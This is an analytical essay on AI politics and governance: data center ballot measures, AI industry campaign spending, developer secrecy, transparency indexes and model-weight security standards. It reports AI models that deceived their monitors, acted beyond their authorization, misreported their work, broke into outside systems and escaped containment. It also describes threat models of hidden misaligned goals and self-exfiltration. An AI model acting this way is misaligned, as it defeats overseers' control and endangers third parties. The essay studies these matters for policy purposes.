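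Local votes on data centers let people act on the issue without abandoning their party. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and opponents of data centers won all but one. A later count of 47 measures, in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), found 44 results against data centers, one in favor and two undecided. Opponents lost in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before large industrial projects are approved.

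Data center restrictions in Ohio often passed by wide margins. Sunbury banned large facilities with 79% of the vote, and Perry approved restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Piqua banned data centers and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta a year earlier. These towns aren't a random sample, since opponents tend to organize ballot measures where they expect to win. But they do show that voters can turn their concern into law without going through a legislature. The laws mostly affect future construction, and WVXU expects projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned.

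### Catastrophe, electricity bills or jobs

The NBC question combined AI with data centers, so its 56% doesn't measure how many voters had a catastrophe in mind. People's stated reasons for opposing data centers are more informative. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults that asked them to explain their opposition in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before it was deployed on a massive scale.

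Fear of catastrophe could explain some of that 13%, but probably not most of it. Ohio voters gave WVXU similar reasons, chiefly electricity bills, noise, pollution and water, and also complained that officials had not been open about planned projects. Birnbaum reports that electricity costs, water and noise were also the main reasons in Quinnipiac's March poll.

Opposition to data centers may also reflect wider fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' anxiety about losing their jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. He has an interest in reading the vote broadly, but voters in the CBS exit poll who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a local data center, which gives his view some support. Some campaigns also raised catastrophic risk. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After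 $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) quotes Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia warning of human extinction in his victory speech, though nothing suggests that this warning was the reason he won decisively.

It's also unclear how many votes any of these concerns changed. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump and emphasized the economy. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women said the cost of living was crucial to their vote, whereas only 23% of all voters in the NBC poll said the same of data centers.

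In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to favor Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people may have adopted the view of a candidate they already preferred. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes a *Newsweek* analysis which found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose. Many Republicans lost that night for other reasons, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of data centers. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had turned against new data centers before the election and still lost.

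The midterms are therefore fairly good evidence that concern about AI can win local votes and shape what candidates promise, but weak evidence that concern about catastrophic risk can do either.

### Industry money

Two groups with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the campaign. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won.

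These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026) analyzed campaign-finance records up to late October and found that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

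The groups had spent much more in the primaries, $50.7 million. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who was running for a House seat in Manhattan. He lost in June, even though, by NDTV Profit's figures, Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. His defeat therefore doesn't clearly show that the industry can punish legislators who regulate it.

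That victory cost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million. Brockman backed out of it because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly. Their concern changed his political giving, but not how OpenAI tests its models.

Campaign spending didn't reliably win a candidate's agreement or the election. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, it spent more than $4.1 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost.

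Some of the same donors also gave money individually. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. This money cannot all be counted as spending on AI policy, since wealthy donors have other interests too.

Money may matter more after an election than before it. As NDTV Profit points out, a federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so an opponent who wins over a few legislators at one stage can stop or weaken it.

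### What the new majorities have promised

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats are four short. To override a veto by Trump, who has opposed strict AI rules, they would need two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives, up to 31 more than they have, and 67 senators, up to 11 more.

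Democrats have promised many investigations, which don't need the president's signature, and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is among the planned subjects. Committees can demand documents and testimony, so voters' anger about data centers could indirectly lead to the release of information about dangerous models. Rivalry within the party may slow this down. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

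Members have also proposed many bills, ranging from mandatory risk frameworks to a ban on superintelligent AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Stronger public pressure may even make agreement harder. Lau and colleagues describe Lori Trahan, a Democrat, reworking a bipartisan bill on frontier models into a stricter version that her Republican coauthor has not yet endorsed.

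The outgoing Senate moved faster on energy. Six days after the election, it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would, among other things, protect households from energy costs linked to data centers. The bill dates from September, so it didn't result from the election, but it addresses a concern voters had expressed.

### A bill that died in Utah

State legislatures may act sooner than Congress, but a state bill can fail even with broad initial support. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on February 12 a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to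 the bill. The bill then died in the Senate.

The order of events suggests that the letter mattered, but it doesn't prove that the bill would have passed without it. If the letter was decisive, public concern failed to become law at the last step because the White House persuaded the state's leaders to drop a bill that their own party's legislators had supported. It didn't have to change anyone's mind about AI risk to do this.

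Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the June Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Republican voters clearly didn't regard his defiance of the White House as disqualifying. The result can't be read simply as a vote for HB 286, since many things affect a primary and Fiefia was also known for a law on users' rights to their data.

### Objections to relying on public alarm

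One objection is that alarmed voters get laws aimed at the wrong target. A ban on data centers in Piqua doesn't make a developer test its models or protect their weights, and the developer can build or rent computing power elsewhere. If bans spread, they could slow AI development as a whole. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity. Some people who fear AI would welcome a slowdown, but it would affect careful developers as well as careless ones.

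Supporters of public pressure can reply that voters need only choose legislators, not draft laws. In the same election, voters elected Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to the House. This argument holds only if such legislators can turn a mandate about electricity bills into support for model safety rules, which they have yet to do in Congress.

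Another worry is that people stop listening to warnings when the predicted disaster doesn't arrive. Research on tornado warnings provides some evidence for this. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. Concern about AI has not declined in Pew's surveys since 2023, but people could stay uneasy in general while paying less attention to each new warning. Warnings about specific, checkable events, such as a reported break-in, should remain more credible than predictions of extinction by a certain year.

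The most serious objection is that experts can influence policy more effectively than the public can. They can tell a useful testing rule from a useless one, and a few of them can advise a legislature or a company directly. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before AI became a major election issue, so a disclosure law doesn't always need strong concern among voters.

However, experts can easily lose influence when few voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually gets its way on issues the public ignores, because it has expertise and access. Many AI experts also work for the companies that the laws would regulate. Experts are probably more useful for deciding what a law should require, while public pressure is more useful for getting it past organized opposition. In Utah, the bill failed even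 though a committee had already agreed on what the law should require.

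## What developers keep secret and how secrecy could raise risk

AI developers control much of what voters and experts can find out. This secrecy isn't dangerous in itself, since a company could hide nearly everything and still be careful, or publish its test results and ignore them. Showing that secrecy raises risk requires an explanation of how keeping information inside a company makes an accident more likely or more severe, and evidence that this happens.

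### The argument against training AGI in secret

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo writes that a company may well train artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of the decade. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks the company would by default hide this achievement for some months, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Few employees would need to know, because the system could do much of the company's research itself.

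Secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to judge whether the system was safe. They would have to decide, for example, whether a model that behaves well in tests is only pretending to share its makers' goals, and whether a safer but weaker design is worth the delay. Their warnings would go to an equally small group of executives and White House officials, who could dismiss them without anyone outside the group knowing. Kokotajlo expects the company to involve the president early, because a president who already supports the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

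He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes to be aligned. Developers can find and fix many faults, but a capable system with the wrong goals may try to hide them. If it also has wide access to the company's computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. If the system were aligned, the few people in charge could still use it to seize power, or just to escape prosecution for reckless decisions they had made.

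Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies disclose everything except their models' weights and code. Once its models reached certain scores, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them. It would also publish a safety case, a written argument that the system does not endanger the public, and let employees criticize it openly. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared it would intensify the race between developers, but he now thinks they will race regardless. He says he is not confident in this argument and is even less confident in these particular policies.

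He estimates that openness would apply 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety. The benefit depends on whether the extra people would notice different things. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a hidden flaw and each reviewer has an independent 2% chance of finding it. Thirty reviewers would have a 45% chance of finding it, and 300 would have a 99.8% chance. But if all 300 relied on the same test, and the model detected that test and behaved well, the extra reviewers would add nothing. Variety among reviewers probably matters more than their number, as the disagreement between OpenAI and one outside evaluator over GPT-6.2's biological capability suggests.

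The claim about small groups has some support. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its internal safety advisers. It also found that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

Kokotajlo's prediction that companies would hide their strongest systems has been less accurate so far. Anthropic announced Mythos months before releasing a version to the public, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, and METR published an estimate of how much an unreleased Anthropic model was speeding up research. Companies have reasons to advertise a powerful model, including attracting investors and staff. Neither example rules out hidden systems, and AGI would give a company much stronger reasons for secrecy than Mythos did.

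### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can keep outsiders from learning how a model behaves by using it only internally, even if the model's existence is public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, describes internally deployed systems as the ones that outside AI researchers understand least. Apollo acknowledges that its account suffers from a lack of information about how companies use these systems. It also describes a possible loophole in which a rule that applies when a company releases a model may never apply to one that only employees use, although regulators could in theory interpret some existing frameworks to cover it.

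According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies may configure a model differently for internal use than for public use, give it privileged access to their own systems, and use it for higher-stakes work, such as developing the next model. When customers notice a fault in a public model, they complain, journalists write about it, and the company often fixes it. Only employees can notice a fault in a model used internally, and by the time they do, its work may already have shaped the next model.

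According to the paper, current AI regulation requires little disclosure while a model is being developed or used internally, and most duties begin at release. Drug regulation starts earlier, since an American company generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission before it first tests a new drug on people. If anything, the case for early oversight is stronger for AI, because the first people to take a new drug bear the risk themselves, whereas employees who use a new model may mainly endanger others. California's law does cover some internal use.

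Outside testing can also come too late to make internal use safer. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. It also had no written policy of notifying any outside body if it found that an unreleased model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, but its answers describe its practices shortly before the Hugging Face incident.

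Employees have reported worrying behavior in unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or misled the people monitoring them. The sources said the models were sometimes impossible to control during tests. Outsiders can't check these claims, which is part of the problem with secrecy. Anthropic did not dispute the general point in its reply, and said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

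Outsiders learned of faults in GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI chose to describe them. OpenAI cancelled the model's release in late September, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short at staying within its authorization and at telling users what work it had done. A company that cancels a release can still use the model internally, and it publishes a system card only for a model it releases.

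### Scoring what companies disclose

Two regular indexes measure how much developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition, and Exame still treated it as the latest in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

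The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each item on which it discloses enough about its flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and the measures to prevent theft of its weights, and 36 cover its distribution and use. In 2023 the researchers sent each company its scores before publication so that it could dispute them, and in later editions they have discussed the disclosures with companies at greater length.

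| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' own searches for 6 | Revised 100 | 40.69 | 95 |

The rise and fall in scores partly reflect these changes in method. In their 2024 reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each earned a point, the average score would have been about 41 without them, almost the same as in 2025. Much of the apparent progress in 2024 therefore came from researchers asking companies to fill in a report. In 2025, the researchers asked harder or different questions and included secretive newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14.

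Still, changes in method and membership don't account for the whole decline. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a decline under any scoring method. Anthropic lost only 5 points, though it was among the companies that didn't submit a report.

IBM scored 95, so a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the list. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may well demand such information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

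The index measures what companies say about released models. It gives no credit for careful safety practices that companies keep private, and it can miss a dangerous model that only employees use. It also weights every indicator equally, so publishing water use earns a company as many points as publishing risk thresholds, although the thresholds would tell the public far more about catastrophic risk.

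The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is meant to measure safety itself. For the summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They sent a 35-question survey to nine companies, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades. Companies can supply evidence through the survey, but the institute's account of its grading describes no way for them to dispute a grade before publication.

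Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where 4.0 is an A. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Mistral, assessed for the first time, scored lowest with 0.33, and the average across all nine companies was about 1.27. The institute added two indicators after the previous edition, on safety incidents and military use, so OpenAI's drop from C+ to C could reflect the new criteria as well as its conduct.

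Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−, and no other company scored above a D+. But the grade covers more than disclosure, since its ten indicators include a company's positions on safety legislation and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

The institute concedes that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful and that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Companies rarely publish how much they spend on protecting their model weights, so the institute can't assess this spending. A low grade for a more secretive company mainly shows that outsiders have little evidence that the company is careful.

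### Late and missing system cards

Developers have sometimes released a model before its system card, or without one. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, a product head for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the model "experimental", had already tested its safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. People were already using the model before general availability, so calling it experimental did little to limit their exposure.

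In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a system card. OpenAI had already released stronger models and described their risks, which makes that explanation more reasonable. In July, xAI released Grok 4, and it published a model card about six weeks later. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

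In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would report on significant new models, but the promise left them much freedom to decide which models were significant and when a release was complete. All three releases came before California's law took effect in January 2026.

A model card published on time can also omit relevant information. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests, and that the model card summary hadn't mentioned them. The company said it gives more detail in full reports for models it considers new, the last of which was Gemini 3 Pro. The adjustments may well have been harmless, but readers of the card had no reason to suspect that Google had tested a slightly different model from the one it released.

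### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that leaders from Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company commits to monitoring its models during training and use, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, and having an outside auditor or evaluator assess it independently. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes any problems. None of these commitments requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. According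 to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it states no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But if the companies keep their word, the outside audits would be a real change, because the Future of Life Institute found in July that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests.

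There are reasons to doubt that they will. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. All four companies have now signed the accord. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the July findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The government has not always favored openness either. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials were withholding their own rules for frontier models.

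### Why companies keep secrets

The most familiar reason for withholding information is to protect trade secrets. Developers spend heavily on finding good training data and efficient methods, and a competitor who learned them could copy the results cheaply. This helps explain why Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about data and computing power. IBM's high score may also be a poor guide for OpenAI or Anthropic, since IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models and has less to lose by describing its own. But protecting trade secrets is a much stronger reason to withhold some kinds of information than others. For instance, a developer could describe how a model evaded its monitors without revealing how to build the model.

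Disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits. Anthropic settled a copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its data sources makes it easier for other plaintiffs to find grounds for a claim. Safety admissions carry similar risks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized in September for an intrusion into Australian government websites. At the time, Florida's attorney general was seeking an injunction to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. He had sued in June, so the apology didn't prompt the lawsuit, but a company lawyer could still see a risk in admitting a safety failure while the case was pending.

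Legal liability can also encourage disclosure. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to warn investors of material risks, and makes it liable if it misleads them. KBC, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic planned to tell prospective shareholders about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Candid companies may also attract criticism that secretive ones escape. For example, when OpenAI disclosed the order of its tests in a survey answer, the Future of Life Institute credited it for the disclosure and then recommended that it assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. Companies that ignored the survey made no such admission for reviewers to criticize. Openness still helped overall, since the four highest-ranked companies had all answered the survey.

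The stock market offers weaker evidence. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading on the day Axios published its report about unreleased models, but one morning's trading can't show that the report caused the fall. If investors punish bad safety news, a law requiring every developer to disclose the same things would help candid companies, because competitors could no longer look safer by staying silent.

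### Whether secrecy has caused harm

To show that secrecy caused a particular harm, an investigator would need evidence that the company knew of the danger, that a person or agency outside the company didn't, and that this outsider could and probably would have prevented some of the damage if told. Showing that a secretive company had an accident is not enough, since the accident might have happened without the secrecy.

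Some cases in other industries come close to this standard. In a 2015 settlement with the US Justice Department, General Motors admitted concealing an ignition switch defect from its safety regulator. The switch could turn off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. A compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths, many of them before the period when GM admitted concealing it. Once the defect was public, GM could recall the cars and replace the switches. An AI regulator may not have a remedy this simple for a model whose faults nobody fully understands.

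Warnings reportedly stayed inside OpenAI before the incidents of 2026. MK's *Сотрудники OpenAI предупреждали о рисках ИИ, но их проигнорировали* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a *New York Times* report, says that two employees told managers months in advance that testing lacked adequate controls. Managers reportedly pressed for faster testing to meet release dates and added no further protections. If this second-hand account is accurate, the managers' decision caused any harm more directly than secrecy did. Secrecy contributed only if a regulator or the public would have forced a different decision had they known about the warnings.

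The Australian intrusion is a better candidate for a case where secrecy raised risk. KBC reports that OpenAI's models entered the government sites in June, but the public didn't learn of it until September. The Hugging Face incident followed in July. If OpenAI had known of the intrusion in June and announced it promptly, Hugging Face would have had some weeks to prepare for a similar attack, and OpenAI would have been under pressure to suspend similar tests. If OpenAI only discovered the intrusion later, while reviewing its records, then its monitoring failed before July, and a duty to disclose what it knew wouldn't have produced a warning in time.

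## Weak security and proposed security standards

A developer could publish all its test results and still have poor security. The greatest concern is theft of a model's weights, which RAND, an American research organization, calls the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars on computing power and specialist staff to produce these weights. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* points out that a thief would get much of the resulting capability without paying to develop it.

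In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both models were weak by today's standards, and neither leak led to a known catastrophe. The case for stronger security therefore depends mainly on what a thief could do with a much more capable model and how easily someone could steal one.

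### What a thief gains

When people use Claude or ChatGPT, the model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after discovering use of Claude that could support biological weapons development. The developer can do none of this if a thief runs a copy of the model on his own computers. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

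A company also can't undo the theft of a model. It can change a stolen password, but it can't recall files that others have copied or switch off a model running elsewhere.

A copy without safeguards makes a catastrophe more likely, and so does each additional holder. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of letting someone use its model for a catastrophic attack. If three less careful groups obtain copies, and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one such attack in a given year rises to about 15%. The permanence of the loss mainly affects how severe a catastrophe would be. A developer can cut off a customer it catches preparing an attack, but nobody can cut off a thief's access, so the thief can continue or try again.

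Model theft can also shorten a careful developer's lead. A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend some of that time on testing. If a rival steals the model, the company must either test less or risk falling behind, and less testing makes an accident more likely.

The danger from stolen model weights depends largely on who steals them. A foreign intelligence service has the skills to steal weights and access to the computers needed to run them, but it has little reason to start a pandemic. A terrorist group might want to start one, but would find it much harder to steal the weights and get the computing power. The danger is greater if a state steals a model and then guards it badly, or uses it for attacks that serve its interests.

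The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Such software would be very useful to a state, because intelligence services already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that US officials also said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

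### RAND's five security levels

Developers and officials usually discuss the security of model weights using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale is meant to give both groups a shared language, because a company that calls its security "strong" may mean that it can stop criminals, while an official may take it to mean that the company can stop China.

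The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill, time and money. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class that a developer's defenses would probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
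| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the team identified 38 distinct types of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each. The team also proposed preliminary measures for each security level. Each level depends on which attackers a company can stop, so a company could adopt every measure listed for SL3 and still fall short if its staff applied them carelessly.

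The attacker's budget is a thousand times larger at SL5 than at SL3. A well-run company can reach SL3 largely through good practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them and hiring outsiders to test its defenses. At SL5, it has to assume that the attacker knows of software flaws nobody else has found, can recruit its employees and can tamper with equipment before delivery. Nevo and his colleagues therefore recommended completely isolated networks for work on the weights, and new hardware that lets people use a model but not copy it. They expected this to take years of further investment.

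Isolating model weights is especially awkward for AI companies because they sell access to their models over the internet. They need the same weights to serve millions of customers.

### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, describes protections called ASL-3, named after the company's AI safety levels. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are separate standards that cover roughly similar attackers. Anthropic says it protects the weights of its stronger models against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminals and corporate spies. This claim excludes state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic writes that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently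 achieved".

The report lists ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes the weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Anthropic does not publish its limit, but in a hypothetical case, copying two terabytes of weights at ten megabytes per second would take more than two days, giving the security team time to notice.

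Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Read literally, this could include some employees of the cloud companies that run Claude. The ASL-3 standard's exclusion for insiders used to be narrower. Until May 14, 2025, it explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic first applied it to a model.

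Insider theft is a real concern. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to his personal account. He didn't take model weights, but Google has far more security experience than most AI developers.

Other evidence on developers' levels is mostly informal. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers had just about finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, and said that companies don't publish this. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that two people familiar with security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had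 conceded in its August risk report that it could not stop the most advanced state attackers, and said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either.

Nobody has published the assessments behind these ratings. Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* report, according to Daily Sabah, and Newmoney stresses that the ratings are a judgment of how well the companies would withstand an attack, not a finding that anyone has stolen their weights. OpenAI replied that security was a priority and that it had several layers of protection, Newsit reports. The trust that oversees Anthropic could have had the company's account checked by requesting an outside review of its risk report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that it had not done so for the August edition. Still, Anthropic's admission, Rosen's assessment and the unnamed sources all suggest that security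 is weak, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate its own.

Unauthorized users can also gain access to a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the August report, describes how a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models for unassigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The company could revoke the contractors' access because they didn't have the weights.

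Protecting weights also differs from containment, which means keeping a working model inside its permitted environment. The Hugging Face incident was a containment failure, as were the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some defenses serve both purposes. A limit on outgoing data, for example, applies to both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. But thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself.

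### Describing security or meeting a standard

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. They must follow what they publish, though they may redact details that would endanger their security. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that admitted it could not stop a foreign intelligence service would still comply. A theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a rival state could steal a developer's best model without triggering the duty to report such incidents.

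Requiring companies to describe their security is still useful. Outsiders know which attackers Anthropic excludes because it published the list, and a government can use such a list to decide where companies need its help. But a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice sets out what this involves. Providers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has refused to.

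Under the final text of the Code, a company must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given how capable its models are and will become. An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal, such as encrypting weights, restricting access to them, and having independent experts test the defenses. A company can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same result. The appendix also covers attempts by a model to copy out its own weights.

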